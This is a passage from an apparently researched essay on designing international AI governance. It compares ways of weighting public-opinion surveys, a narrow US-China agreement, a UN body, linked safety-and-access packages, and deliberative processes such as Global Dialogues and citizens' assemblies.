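If each adult counts equally, the populations matter. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, Italy 50 million and India 1 billion, so the average is:

(270 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 1,000 × 19) / 1,320 = 26.5%

The same answers yield about 40% or about 27%, depending on the calculation. In the one that yields 27%, Indians make up about three-quarters of the total and Italians less than 4%.

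Other choices matter as well. About 26% of Indians gave no answer, compared with only 1% or 2% of Italians and Americans. Leaving these people out raises the second figure to 33%. Many others said they were equally concerned and excited (38% of Americans, 37% of Italians and 39% of Indians), and counting them as concerned has a bigger effect than changing the weights:

| What counts equally | Mainly concerned | Mainly or equally concerned |
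|---|---|---|
| Each country | 40% | 78% |
| Each adult | 27% | 65% |
| Each adult who answered | 33% | 82% |

None of these methods of combining countries' rankings is neutral. Giving each country equal weight resembles a vote in the UN General Assembly, and giving each adult equal weight resembles a referendum. An analyst could also give more weight to people with more at stake, but would then have to decide who has more at stake.

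Some findings hold however countries are weighted. More than half the people in each of the three countries were at least partly concerned, so any weighted average will also show a majority. Likewise, if more people in every country worry about fraud than about loss of control, fraud ranks higher under any weighting. In the seven-country experiment on AI regulation, government-made international safety rules did better than a typical proposal in every country. Such findings are a safer basis for international rules than a single global average.

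### A narrow agreement among the leading AI powers

The quickest design would be an agreement on loss of control and AI-enabled weapons among the few countries that build the most capable systems, chiefly the United States and China. Those two governments represent only about a fifth of humanity. The other four-fifths would have no government in the negotiations, although a failure could kill them too.

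*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026), compares the race between AI powers to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will settle for a hare.

Suppose, for illustration, that two rival countries each value a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone at 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down too, slowing down has an expected value of 4*p*, which is more than 3 only if *p* is above 75%. Two countries that both want a shared slowdown might therefore race because each sees only a 60% chance that the other will slow down.

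Inspections could raise *p*. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who work for AI companies and use the companies' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival government. They call for verification along with a witness all sides trust.

The kind of agreement needed depends on whether the comparison is right. If racing were worth 5 to a country whose rival slowed down, that country would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

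Public opinion in China and the United States offers limited support for such an agreement. In the seven-country experiment, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Parallel surveys in both countries also found that people trust their own government most on AI and the rival government least. But distrust of a rival may make people want a treaty that binds it, and these surveys don't test that.

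Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults in spring 2025, and 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, more than half of those who chose a specific option picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. This is weaker support for a treaty than it may seem, because "none of the above" was the most common single answer, a public-private partnership need not involve another country, and operating AI is different from regulating it.

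A narrow agreement would have to earn its legitimacy mostly through results, but if it prevented a loss of control over AI, many people would conclude that the danger had never been real. Fair procedure would therefore matter a great deal. The parties could publish the terms and inspection results, and let any other state join on the same conditions.

### A broad UN body

The UN General Assembly, where every state has a seat, set up the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries came to the first meeting. Small states gain most because every government has the same formal standing, whether it represents ten thousand people or a billion, but citizens gain less if their government ignores their views.

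Inclusiveness slows the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It gives the Dialogue legitimacy but also makes agreement harder, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The next session, in May 2027, is only meant to work towards "common understandings" on priorities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* also lists Security Council deadlock and a shortage of funds among the UN's difficulties. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an American statement against global AI governance at the Security Council as a sharp break with earlier US positions.

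The best public support for this design comes from a conjoint experiment that Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, describe. In mid-2024 they surveyed 45,135 adults online in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. People compared proposals for global AI agreements that varied in four ways:

- **Members:** 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries
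- **Authors:** the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together
- **Enforcement:** global, by several countries, domestic, or none
- **Subject:** user data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general

People preferred agreements with many members, UN leadership and some form of enforcement. This counts against a narrow agreement, especially since China and the United States were among the countries surveyed. But the proposals didn't specify how soon an agreement would take effect. Respondents might have chosen differently if they had been choosing between an agreement of 160 countries starting in 2035 and one of 40 countries starting in 2028. The researchers also surveyed nobody in Africa or Latin America, whose governments have much to gain from a UN process.

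A universal forum can also raise subjects that smaller groups avoid. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the concentration of power among a few technology companies and the lack of capacity in the Global South came up repeatedly in Geneva. None of the three AI declarations compared earlier deals directly with concentrated power.

Binding the strongest countries is harder. In 1997, states frustrated with consensus talks agreed on a ban on anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. That treaty still did a lot of good, because each member could destroy its own mines. A country with no advanced AI company has no dangerous model to give up, and signing a treaty won't by itself stop a foreign company from building one. But the country can refuse to buy or license unsafe products, and a large market such as India or Brazil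 could put real pressure on companies that way.

### A safety core linked to jobs, access and misuse

A third design would combine binding rules on the most dangerous AI systems with commitments on retraining, access to computing power and protection from misuse. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted a similar bargain, giving up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

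The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes such a package for the UN. Its six parts include a global framework for evaluating the most advanced AI and another for capacity and access. Completing all six would take at least the first two Dialogues.

People outside North America and Europe would gain bargaining power as well as a seat. Several proposals from those regions concern what a safety agreement could offer in return:

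- At a Latin American and Caribbean event in Geneva, delegates from the Cayman Islands said that AI companies were arriving but that local people lacked the training for the jobs. G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) reports that participants called for training, monitoring and policy dialogue, and that speakers wanted a collective voice for the region.
- CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026), from a research and advocacy group founded in India, argues that building capacity in developing countries should be central to global AI governance. It also calls for independent audits.
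- Christoph, Lipcsey and Kgomo, writing for the Equiano Institute, an African AI research group, suggest that existing regional blocs share the work. The EU would lead on regulation, the African Union on inclusive development, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations on supply chains.

These priorities come from officials and researchers, not polls, but they fit with what South Africans told interviewers about wanting access to AI. UNDP's *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority* describes the UN development agency's listening exercises, in which several local teams also raised the issues of foreign influence and new forms of dependence. Free access to an American or Chinese model could make that dependence worse, so a package would need to help countries build and test their own systems. The Dialogue's co-chairs similarly asked for "capacity, not access alone", according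 to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

Linking subjects makes negotiations less focused. If a package has four parts, each with an independent 80% chance of agreement, the chance of agreeing on all four is only 41% (0.8⁴). But agreement on one part can depend on another, as when a government that would refuse inspections on their own might accept them in exchange for computing power. Linking therefore helps when governments can trade one part for another, but otherwise mostly adds delay.

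How highly the public ranks a harm is a poor guide to which commitments an international agreement should include. In the survey by Gallego and colleagues, weapons and job displacement were the most common top concerns, and existential risk ranked in the middle of the seven harms listed. Yet in the conjoint experiment, agreements on user data won the most support. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that people may expect rules on data to work better.

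A better test for including a harm in international rules is whether it crosses borders and whether an agreement could reduce it. Fraud easily meets this test, since the scammer, the victim and the company that made the voice-cloning tool may be in three different countries. For job losses, funding retraining would make more sense than an international employment code.

The American and British headline experiments suggest that adding catastrophic risks to a package needn't weaken public support for the rest of it. Negotiators have limited time, however, and could let the safety rules take effect first so that disputes over retraining don't delay those rules. The leading powers would then have less reason to keep their other promises. One solution is to start inspections and payments on the same day. No study seems to have tested whether people prefer a linked package to a safety agreement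 alone.

### Global Dialogues

Public deliberation could inform any of these designs. Polls mostly record what people think before they have heard much about a subject, whereas participants in a deliberation are given information, discuss it and often make recommendations.

The largest attempt to do something similar for AI worldwide is Global Dialogues, run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), written for Prolific, the company that recruits the participants, describes the method. About 1,000 people took part every two months in 2025. Prolific sets quotas by region, so if 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of participants should too. In regions where it has few participants, it gives places to whoever signs up first. Participants spend 30 minutes online answering questions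 in their own words, in one of seven languages, and voting on other people's translated answers.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds of dialogues, which had reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries by the end of 2025. It reports that 55% expected AI to make good jobs harder to find, while 28% expected the opposite. Even so, 53% thought AI would improve their community's well-being, and 23% thought AI would worsen it. The index also found that 87% feared children would become emotionally dependent on AI, a worry pollsters seldom ask about. Its main findings all concern everyday life, so they don't show where participants would rank loss of control.

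The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* covers an eighth round, on work and wealth, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries said how they would run a global fund that shared the wealth from AI. At the start, 52% wanted a small team of experts in charge, but once the fund was global, 69% wanted a large representative council. Asked how to choose its members, 48% preferred expertise, 34% elections and 11% appointment by governments. Most participants wanted a broad body, but only a minority thought elections were the best way to choose it. They might answer differently about a body that could shut down AI systems.

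Other answers in the same round appear to conflict. If AI automated many jobs, 57% would want free public services for their community and 10% would want cash. Yet 67% thought a global AI fund should send people cash, and 9% chose government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, which is plausible because 56% distrusted their government. The questions were also worded differently, which may explain some of the conflict.

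The sample is the main weakness of Global Dialogues. Two-thirds of the people in the eighth round were under 35, and 98% encountered AI at least weekly. An average of 16 people per country is too few to compare countries. The index calls its sample representative of the globe, but quotas only ensure the right number of people from each region, and nobody without internet access can take part. The Collective Intelligence Project itself says that the eighth round is not a nationally representative poll. Half an hour of typing and voting is also closer to a survey than to an assembly whose members question witnesses for days.

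### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to resemble the population. No global assembly on AI seems to have met yet. The nearest model is the Global Citizens' Assembly on food and climate, whose 105 members began work in January 2026, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). If seats were proportional to population, a 105-member assembly would have about 19 Indians and four Americans.

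Assemblies on AI have met locally. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 citizens produced 20 proposals in November 2025.

An essay in Fortune (2023) described a hypothetical global assembly that would set limits on AI and write a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies would work out policies for their own countries. This arrangement would accommodate differences between publics, because people could agree on a few worldwide limits and still rank everyday harms differently. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists a more modest option in which regional panels give public input on scientific reports or before summits.

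An assembly has little influence unless someone has to respond to it. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies therefore asks the UN and the organisers of AI summits to create "docking points", where officials would consider the results of deliberations from around the world. The second Global Dialogue and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva would be early opportunities to do this.

A serious objection to a global, in-person process is that it may take too long. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* calls it the right approach if the world had a few years, but warns that it may not. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* partly answers this objection by suggesting that an assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do, and review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. For example, members might decide in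 advance how long a government could shut down a data centre without a court's approval. The parties to a narrow agreement could then act within such limits without waiting for an assembly each time.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the emphasis on temporary assemblies and proposes focusing on lasting democratic publics instead. A trade union of call-centre workers, for example, can negotiate again every year after an assembly would have disbanded. An assembly's organisers also influence its outcome by choosing the witnesses. Newcomers to a subject may be especially easy to sway, as the Harvard book talk suggested, so an assembly on AI should hear from specialists who disagree with one another.

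Even a well-run citizens' assembly gives a direct voice to very few people, and everyone else has to decide whether to trust it. Before governments spend money on one, researchers could test whether its recommendation would affect public support for a treaty. They could describe the same AI treaty to two random groups in each of several countries, tell only one group that a citizens' assembly had recommended it, and compare how many people in each group would accept it.
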